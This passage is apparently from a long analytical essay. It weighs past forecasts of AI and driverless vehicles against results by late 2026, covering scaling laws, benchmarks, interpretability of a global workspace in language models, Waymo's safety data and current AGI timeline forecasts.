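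The correction also resolved a contradiction. The 2022 constants imply that the best model for a given budget should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The new constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why one ratio can serve for budgets of very different sizes. The best ratio of tokens to parameters grows with the computing budget C as

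D/N ∝ C^((α − β)/(α + β))

If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero. With the new constants, a budget a hundred times larger lowers the best ratio by only about 11 per cent.

Developers often ignore this ratio because a company has to pay for running the model as well as training it. The ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it may be cheaper overall to train a small model for much longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The formula becomes less reliable in such cases. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models keep learning during extremely long training runs, but more slowly than the scaling law predicts.

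### What the loss does not predict

Customers want a language model to write programs or answer questions, and these abilities are harder to forecast than its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined another team's results on 46 tasks. Performance on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got steadily worse, or showed no clear trend.

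Some sudden jumps in ability result from how success is measured. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result. As a model's reliability on each step rises from 80 to 90 to 99 per cent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 35 to 90 per cent. Someone who measured only complete successes would think a new ability had appeared, even though the model had been improving steadily. Lourie and colleagues accept that a better measure removes some jumps, but cite research in which others remained.

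They also found that the loss depends on the text used to measure it. For one task, answering questions about a passage, changing the test text from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

More encouragingly, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled experiments, though less often in realistic ones. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But those abilities can still be hard to predict. A developer with a fixed budget can forecast the loss quite accurately, but not whether the finished model will be able to do an accountant's job.

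### What the methods owe to neuroscience and control theory

The fields that Albus wanted to combine all contributed to these systems. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, came from studies of vision. Hubel and Wiesel had found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small region. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes.

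Reinforcement learning drew on psychology and later influenced neuroscience. Drawing on animal experiments, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn from the difference between the reward they expect and the one they get. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into a more exact theory, temporal-difference learning, which, like Q-learning, updates a prediction at every moment instead of waiting for the final outcome. Schultz, Dayan and Montague then used the theory to explain the firing of dopamine neurons.

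Control theorists worked out the core of backpropagation. In the early 1960s Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson showed how to improve a flight path by starting from the error at the end and working backwards to find how much each earlier control setting had contributed. Training a neural network with many layers poses the same problem, with layers in place of moments in time and connection strengths in place of control settings. Paul Werbos proposed using the method for this in the 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986.

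Albus was therefore right that control theory would be important, although it mainly contributed a method of training rather than steering. The transformer owes less to the brain. Its central operation, "attention", shares its name with a human ability, but engineers developed it to help translation programs find the relevant words in a sentence.

### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but then a simpler method that relies on search or learning outperforms the program because it makes better use of faster computers. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. If he is right, Albus and Barbera were doing the wrong kind of work when they listed dozens of conditions for overtaking a car.

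Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had moved their ingenuity to other tasks, such as choosing the training data and the architecture. A convolutional network can recognise a cat in any part of a picture because its designers built in that ability. People also pay for large amounts of electricity to make up for the knowledge they don't build in. This is a fair correction, but the built-in knowledge is very general, since a designer can assume that objects may appear anywhere in a picture without knowing anything about cats.

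Others think that engineers still need neuroscience for the abilities people share with animals. In 2023 Zador and more than twenty colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to behave like a real one. They argued that newborn animals can do so much because evolution has shaped their circuits, and that engineers could learn from those circuits. This is close to Albus's view of architecture. Their case is strongest for robotics, because robots in 2025 still dropped or missed many objects, and for energy, because brains use far less of it than computers.

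In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models were a good example of his lesson, because they depend on knowledge that people have already written down. Their progress since 2019 seems to support the lesson, but he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models are an intermediate case, because they need people to write knowledge down, though not as rules.

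### What the systems can do

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. In September the foundation reported a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

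That score is for the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is better for comparing models because they all use the same software. The gap between the scores shows that part of a system's ability can come from components people designed by hand, in this case something like a working memory.

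METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a figure of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true figure could be much higher. But a 50 per cent success rate would be unacceptable in most jobs, and the tasks have clear goals that a program or an examiner can check.

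Open-ended work is harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The model did all the engineering itself, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Another company's model did similarly on one of the two questions. Two projects are too few for general conclusions, and the companies have since released stronger models. The failure is still informative because researchers have to judge which results are worth having as well as produce them.

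### Whether this is general intelligence

The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already general. Earlier programs did one thing, such as playing chess, while the language models could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks their makers had not planned for. The two compared them to the first general-purpose electronic computers, which were slow and unreliable but still general. Their case is much stronger now that models also solve unfamiliar games and do long programming jobs.

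François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns something new, not by its skills. A system can acquire any number of skills if its makers provide enough practice. By Chollet's standard, a model that needs trillions of words does badly compared with a child. Its supporters can answer that the training happens once, and that the model can then learn a new game in one sitting. But the ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that Astra's results made it a general intelligence.

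These systems lack the ability to learn on the job more than they lack breadth. After six months at a firm, an employee knows its customers and habits, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it has to rely on notes and stored text. If general intelligence means doing most cognitive tasks that people can do, this gap probably matters more than performance on puzzles, because so much work depends on what people learn on the job. The systems seem general enough for short tasks with clear goals, but the evidence does not yet cover months of open-ended work.

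Either way, their makers got this far without taking the design from neuroscience, which counts against Albus's third premise.

### A theory of training

Researchers are trying to develop a theory of how these machines learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, which would explain training as mechanics explains the motion of objects. Researchers who study these machines have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every connection and every step of learning, and can repeat any experiment.

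One of their examples uses the same mathematics as the shower with the adjustable tap. Suppose the loss depends on a single parameter x and equals ½ax², where a is the curvature of the valley. The slope is ax, so each training step changes x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

This shrinks towards zero only if the curvature a is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. Above that, each step overshoots by more than the last.

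When experimenters trained real networks on a complete dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss typically rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed there. Theorists can explain that it stops rising because, above that level, training steps overshoot and push the network towards regions where the loss is flatter. They cannot yet explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks. Engineers can also use theory to choose the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one.

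Cagnetta and colleagues went further and tried to predict part of a scaling law from the statistics of text. Words that are far apart tell a reader less about each other, and the correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks roughly as n^−c. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√P. A network can therefore use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/2c). If the benefit of longer context makes the avoidable loss shrink as n^−g, then

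avoidable loss ∝ P^(−g/2c)

If we take c to be 1 for simplicity, a hundred times more data lets the network use context from ten times as far back. The team measured g at 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories, so the avoidable loss would fall to 10^−0.325, or 47 per cent, of what it was.

The predicted rates closely matched those of small models trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles. The theory explains these rates by connecting a law of learning to something measurable in the text. However, the team had to train networks to measure g, and the theory covers only cases where data is the limiting factor. Simon and colleagues count it as progress but say that nobody can yet predict such rates reliably in realistic conditions.

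Simon and colleagues also admit that theory plays little part in everyday practice and that engineers found most training methods by trial and error. Sceptics say that decades of searching would have produced a theory if one existed. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have had large, successful networks to study only recently. That is a reason to keep looking, but Albus and his allies also said for years that a theory was imminent.

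Even a complete mechanics of learning would fall short of a theory of intelligence. It would predict averages such as the loss. Simon and colleagues expect it to be too low-level to explain what a network has learned about a subject such as medicine. They leave that to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, which they describe as still largely qualitative.

### Similarities between networks and brains

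A theory of intelligence should apply to animals as well as machines, so it would be easier to find if both solved problems in the same way. There are some striking similarities in vision. The first layers of image-recognition networks usually learn to detect edges, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex.

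The likeness may come from the pictures rather than a shared mechanism. Photographs are full of edges, so almost any efficient system would learn to detect them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2023) objected that predicting a neuron's activity doesn't show that a network processes images as people do. For example, some networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture while people rely on shape. Simon and colleagues call the extent of the correspondence controversial, and warn that even the similarity between two networks depends on how researchers measure it.

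In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a different kind of similarity in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that people are unaware of. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it, and people can then report it and reason with it. The researchers looked for a similar workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

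The researchers started with what the model could report. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the network's activity would affect the chance of each token appearing at that point or later in the text, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. This gave them, for each token, a pattern of activity indicating that the model was ready to produce it, whether or not it did. They then tested whether the same patterns served the other functions of a workspace.

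In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, and the patterns for 9 and then 7 appeared inside the model. In another, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in the passage's language and named the franc as the country's old currency. It could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish, so the swap changed what the model could report and reason about, but not its automatic command of the language. When the researchers suppressed the strongest patterns, the model kept most of its basic abilities but did much worse at flexible reasoning.

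Nobody designed this division of labour. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache think that it appeared during training because it is useful for flexible planning, and they call the finding a landmark (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Their enthusiasm deserves some caution, because the result favours a theory they helped develop. Anthropic says in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it invited their commentary and that their theory inspired much of the work. An outside article, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which is welcome but much less than a full replication.

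The differences are also large. The brain keeps information in its workspace by passing signals around loops, whereas a transformer passes them through its layers once for each token. The model has no obviously separate specialised processors. It seems to hold about six distinct ideas at once, compared with three or four for a person. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly or not at all. Later tests found a similar effect when the model faced ambiguous evidence, but Gurnee and colleagues are unsure whether it is the same one. Dehaene and Naccache add that the model has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

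The result still counts in favour of a general theory, because the tests could have failed. If the patterns behind the model's reports had played no part in its reasoning, swapping them would have changed only what it said about the passage. Gurnee and colleagues also used the theory to design a training method. They reasoned that if a model thinks with the same patterns it uses for speech, training what it would say should change how it thinks. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they suppressed the new patterns. A theory of one brain function has thus led to useful predictions about a machine, as Albus had hoped, although it covers only a small part of what the brain or the machine can do.

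### The comparison with steam engines

Simon and colleagues compare deep learning with the steam engine, which also came before its theory. The comparison shows how much is still missing. Carnot's work led to a limit on the efficiency of any engine that turns heat into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C can't turn more than 1 − 293/373, or 21 per cent, of its heat into work, whatever its design. The formula told engineers what to change, since hotter steam raises the limit.

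Researchers got the constant E in the scaling law, which looks like a limit of this kind, by fitting a curve to one family of networks and one collection of text. Two fits to overlapping data gave values of 1.69 and 1.82. E also limits how well a network can predict text, and nobody knows what limit, if any, that places on intelligence. Scaling laws are closer to Boyle's law, which described how gases behave about two centuries before physicists explained why. Steam engineers also had an accepted measure of what they wanted to improve, which was how much water an engine raised for each bushel of coal. AI developers have no equally accepted measure of intelligence.

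Thermodynamics eventually helped physiologists understand animals. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use into movement. A heat engine that efficient, with its cold side at body temperature, would need a hot side at about 140 °C, so physiologists concluded that muscles must work in some other way. A theory of trained networks might help neuroscience in the same way, by showing that the brain cannot use some of the methods that work in machines.

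## How the dated forecasts turned out

Albus gave dates for unmanned ground vehicles, though not for a mind, and all of them have now passed. In the talk, he said usable autonomous driving could be ready by 2008 for convoys and for carrying soldiers' loads, and by 2010 for scouting, laying smoke and similar jobs. He said vehicles could drive as well as people, on and off the road, by 2012, could match human tactical behaviour by 2015, and would outperform people by 2025.

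Albus said in the same talk that military and industrial money was flowing, which weakens the defense that he only said what "could" happen and that any miss came from nobody spending enough. The vagueness of "human level" matters more. It may mean crashing no more often than people, driving wherever people drive, or driving without help, and a machine can pass one of these tests years before the others. The table uses tests that Albus could reasonably have accepted.

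| Forecast | Test | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convoys and load-carrying, 2008 | Soldiers use the vehicles routinely, not just in trials | Missed |
| Scouting and similar jobs, 2010 | The same, with vehicles that mostly drive themselves | Missed |
| Human-level driving on roads, 2012 | No more crashes per mile than people, with nobody at the wheel | Reached in some cities, about ten years late |
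| | Drives wherever and whenever a licensed driver can | Not reached |
| | Needs no more help than a licensed driver | Unknown |
| Human-level driving off road, 2012 | As fast and reliable as a soldier on unfamiliar ground | Not shown |
| Human-level tactical behaviour, 2015 | Handles surprises in combat as well as a trained scout | Missed |
| Better than people, 2025 | Clearly beats people on the tests above | Met for safety on city streets only |

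On the same slide, Albus wrote that vehicles with human-level performance were achievable "within two decades". For city driving, that forecast was more accurate than his exact dates.

### From a desert race to a taxi service

Cars could already steer themselves on good roads when Albus made these forecasts. The National Research Council described a 1995 drive across the United States in which a system called RALPH steered a van for 2,796 of 2,850 miles, while a person controlled the speed, changed lanes and avoided other vehicles. City driving was much less advanced. One of the best systems for recognising junctions had found every branch at 33 of 35 junctions, but a city driver might pass that many in a quarter of an hour.

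Progress was fast after the failed desert race of 2004. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, had a laser that could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, much like the one on Demo III. Its software used the laser to find safe ground nearby, learned how that ground appeared in camera images, and searched the images for more of it, up to about 70 metres away. In 2007 DARPA held a race through a mock city with moving traffic but no pedestrians, and six of the eleven finalists completed it.

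Google started its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, only in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, although 2012 could have seemed realistic to someone who watched that race. The 2009 and 2020 dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The service then grew quickly, reaching 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

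### Whether the taxis are safer than people

The best independent evidence comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that had not yet been peer-reviewed. The researchers compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. Companies have to report even slight scrapes to the federal government, but people often don't report theirs to anyone, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

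They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68 per cent lower, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers do. They may also get hit from behind less often, though the data are too limited to be sure.

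Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer. The agreement is reassuring because the two use very different baselines:

| | Waymo's cars, injury crashes per million miles | People, injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
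| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's figure for human drivers is higher partly because it adds an estimate of unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy districts where Waymo's cars mostly drive. The company's figure for its own cars is higher partly because it includes minor injuries that IIHS left out. In September Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The reduction in injuries is hard to dispute, but the 841 is an estimate that depends on the baseline used for human drivers.

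Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than the number. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes, and it matched the official coding of crash type only 74 per cent of the time, but its errors would have to be large and one-sided to produce these gaps. However, most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's.

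The comparison with human drivers makes the cars look safer than they are. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang found that this accounts for roughly 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. The average human driver is also a weak benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

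Fatal crashes are too rare for the IIHS data to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and the chance of having none would be e^−1.1, or 33 per cent. They had none, which proves very little. Waymo's longer record is better evidence. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing death or serious injury, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

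### Where the taxis can't go, and who helps them

Both comparisons leave out motorways, and the cities in Waymo's data get hardly any snow. IIHS states that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions. Waymo began offering motorway rides, but *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that it stopped them everywhere in November. Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones.

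Weather is also a problem for driverless cars. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) describes a recall in May, after floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road. Waymo operates no farther north than Denver, and Tesla, which began offering driverless rides in 2025, offers them only in Texas and Florida. A newly licensed teenager may drive less safely than these cars but can drive outside their service areas, including in a Minnesota winter.

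The cars also get help from remote workers, who usually advise a car in a confusing situation and leave the steering to it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that at Waymo only a special team in the United States may move a stopped vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that his staff asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say. Nobody outside these companies can judge Albus's forecast by this measure without knowing whether a car needs help once a week, which would make it nearly independent, or every mile.

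Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information, although the companies said their cars reject dangerous advice. The crash statistics include any harm from such mistakes, so they remain a fair measure of safety. But they measure the car and its remote helpers together, whereas Albus promised a vehicle that could operate without human help.

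### Off the road and in battle

The Army planned to use the technology that Demo III tested in a large fleet of robots. According to *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, it intended to buy about 1,200 load-carrying and light armed robots of 5,000 to 7,000 pounds, and 675 larger ones at about $5 million each. The Pentagon's testers warned in 2004 that the robots still could not escape from danger, cope with losing radio contact, or avoid firing on their own side.

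Future Combat Systems, the modernisation programme that was to pay for them, was discontinued. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled its manned vehicles in 2009, and by 2011 the Army had dropped the last vehicle in the load-carrying family.

Convoys should have been the easiest job to automate, because a follower only has to copy the vehicle in front. In 2002 the National Research Council already thought it unlikely that all the necessary technologies would be mature by 2006. The Army gave soldiers their first follower trucks to try in 2019. Albus's date of 2008 was right for mining instead, since a copper mine in Chile began using driverless haul trucks commercially that year. Unlike an army, a mine can keep people off its roads and survey every metre of them.

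Driverless off-road vehicles have improved a lot since Demo III. DARPA's RACER programme, which began in the early 2020s, set out to make vehicles cross unfamiliar country as fast as soldiers drive. In a 2023 experiment in Texas, its vehicles covered more than 150 miles with nobody on board, at up to 30 miles an hour. But DARPA has not shown that they match trained drivers over the range of terrain and weather an army meets. In 2025 the Army gave up its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, partly because of the cost.

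In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used ground robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and attack, but people have steered most of them by remote control. Small flying drones have taken over much of the scouting. They have far fewer obstacles to recognise than a vehicle in tall grass, so armies got unmanned scouts without solving the problem Albus was working on.

### Why the dates were wrong

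Rare situations explain much of the delay in autonomous driving on roads. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way round a roundabout, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles. It will meet some odd event about every 1,000 miles. Trials totalling about 340 miles, like Demo III's, would have had a 70 per cent chance of meeting none on such roads. If engineers dealt with 500 of the kinds, the car would still meet an unsolved one about every 2,000 miles.

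Proving safety takes even longer. Human drivers have one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash for it to be 95 per cent confident that they were at least as safe. No test programme of Albus's time could have covered that distance.

Perception was also harder than his dates allowed for. The Council noted that vehicles of the time recognised obstacles mainly by their shape, so a robot in an open field might swerve around every clump of grass. Albus had expected image understanding to stay difficult for decades, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast of human-level driving by 2012. He may have thought lasers would make it unnecessary. Lasers helped a great deal, but the outline they give of a person doesn't show whether she is about to step off the kerb.

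Lack of funding held back off-road vehicles more than road vehicles. The Army withdrew funding from ground robots, while private investors put billions into driverless taxis. Regulation seems to have caused less of the delay than people often assume. KEDT reports that Texas has allowed autonomous vehicles since 2017, but Waymo began only limited driverless operation there in 2024. Accidents probably caused more delay. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Cruise car dragged another in 2023, and both companies' programmes ended.

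Driverless cars succeeded on city streets partly through methods that Albus had not planned. He would have recognised Waymo's lasers, detailed maps and a planner that looks ahead, but Waymo also relies heavily on neural networks trained on examples, whereas he and Barbera wrote out conditions by hand. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, in *The New Division of Labor*, gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with, because nobody could imagine finding the rules for it. They were probably right about the rules, but this manoeuvre accounts for most of the turning crashes that Jang found to be unusually rare among driverless cars.

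### Simon, Moravec and Kurzweil

Other forecasters made similar but larger mistakes. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, forty years after the prediction, mostly by searching huge numbers of positions and not by reasoning as people do. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and that forecast was wrong however "work" is defined.

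Moravec, like Albus, predicted hardware well but was less accurate about what it would do. In his book *Robot* (1999), he expected general-purpose robots with the intelligence of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040, with reasoning coming last. The order has been almost the reverse, since computers could solve hard mathematical problems before they could reliably tidy a kitchen. His forecast is odd because he had pointed out in 1988 that adult reasoning is easier for computers than a one-year-old's perception and movement.

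In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges in conversation that it is human. He has kept that date, and in 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor $10,000 on it under strict rules. Many experts thought the date absurdly early in 1999, but it now looks reasonable or even cautious.

Kurzweil's wider record is mixed. He judged 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 to be correct, but when Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade a sample of them, they rated 42 per cent true or weakly true. For his 2019 predictions, the figure was only about a quarter. Forecasts about small computers and networks tended to be more accurate than those about how people would live with them.

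### Studies of the record

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to attract funding but far enough that the forecaster may have retired by then. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', but AI Impacts later traced that result to spreadsheet errors.

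A collection of dated forecasts is a poor sample of opinion, because people who expect nothing to happen for a century seldom publish a date. Surveys avoid this problem, but their results can depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Together, they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116.

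An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The difference in wording moved the answer by 69 years, while a year of rapid progress had moved the first date by 13. Quoting a median from such a survey without its question therefore leaves out the more important information.

### Present forecasts

The leading forecasts of 2026 at least specify what would have to happen for them to come true. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports on a panel that the institute surveyed in April and May. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has questions on two kinds of general AI. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its members' estimates, most recently in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026).

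| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes a Turing test, a test of common sense in language and a school mathematics exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
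| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program | Mid-2028 |

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well at predicting other events. Their median date and the experts' both assume that such AI will exist before 2100. The panel's median estimate of that chance was 80 per cent. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance by then is roughly 40 per cent, so the panel's unconditional median would be later than 2050.

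The forecasters disagree by less than the 22 years between their dates, because the dates are for different milestones. A company could stop needing human programmers in 2028 while lawyers, teachers and managers still outperform machines. Existing systems can probably do most of what the Metaculus question about weakly general AI requires, so its date may depend partly on when somebody tests a single system on every requirement.

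Some real disagreement remains. Kokotajlo and his colleagues rely heavily on METR's measurements and assume that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, AI that could do 16-hour tasks in spring 2026 could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by spring 2028. The Institute's panel seems to expect this growth to slow, or to think that long tasks with clear goals are a poor guide to whole occupations. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

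### What the old forecasts say about the new ones

The long list of failed forecasts, which people often cite as evidence that general intelligence is still far away, is weaker evidence than it seems. Forecasts for 1985, 2000 or 2020 will have failed whether general intelligence arrives in 2032 or 2150, so their failure hardly helps anyone choose between those two dates. It does show that researchers have often been overconfident, which is a good reason to widen the range around any new date.

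The record is more useful on narrower points. Forecasts of computing power have mostly been more accurate than forecasts of what computers would do with it. A large public promise, such as Markram's simulated brain, is weak evidence of when the result will arrive. Machines have tended to reach human level on one measure long before the rest. Driverless cars took 13 years to get from the race through a mock city to a public taxi service, and six years later the taxis still can't go everywhere a human driver can. If office work follows the same pattern, an AI might beat most accountants on ordinary accounts several years before any firm could let it handle an unusual one unsupervised.

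Office work may be automated faster than driving. A program that fails a test can be run again a thousand times in an afternoon, while a collision can't be undone. A software company can release an improved model to every customer at once, but Waymo has to prepare each city. Forecasters today can also watch systems that already do part of the job, which Simon couldn't do in 1965. But spectators at the 2007 race could also watch cars do part of the driving, and those who expected driverless taxis within five years were wrong.
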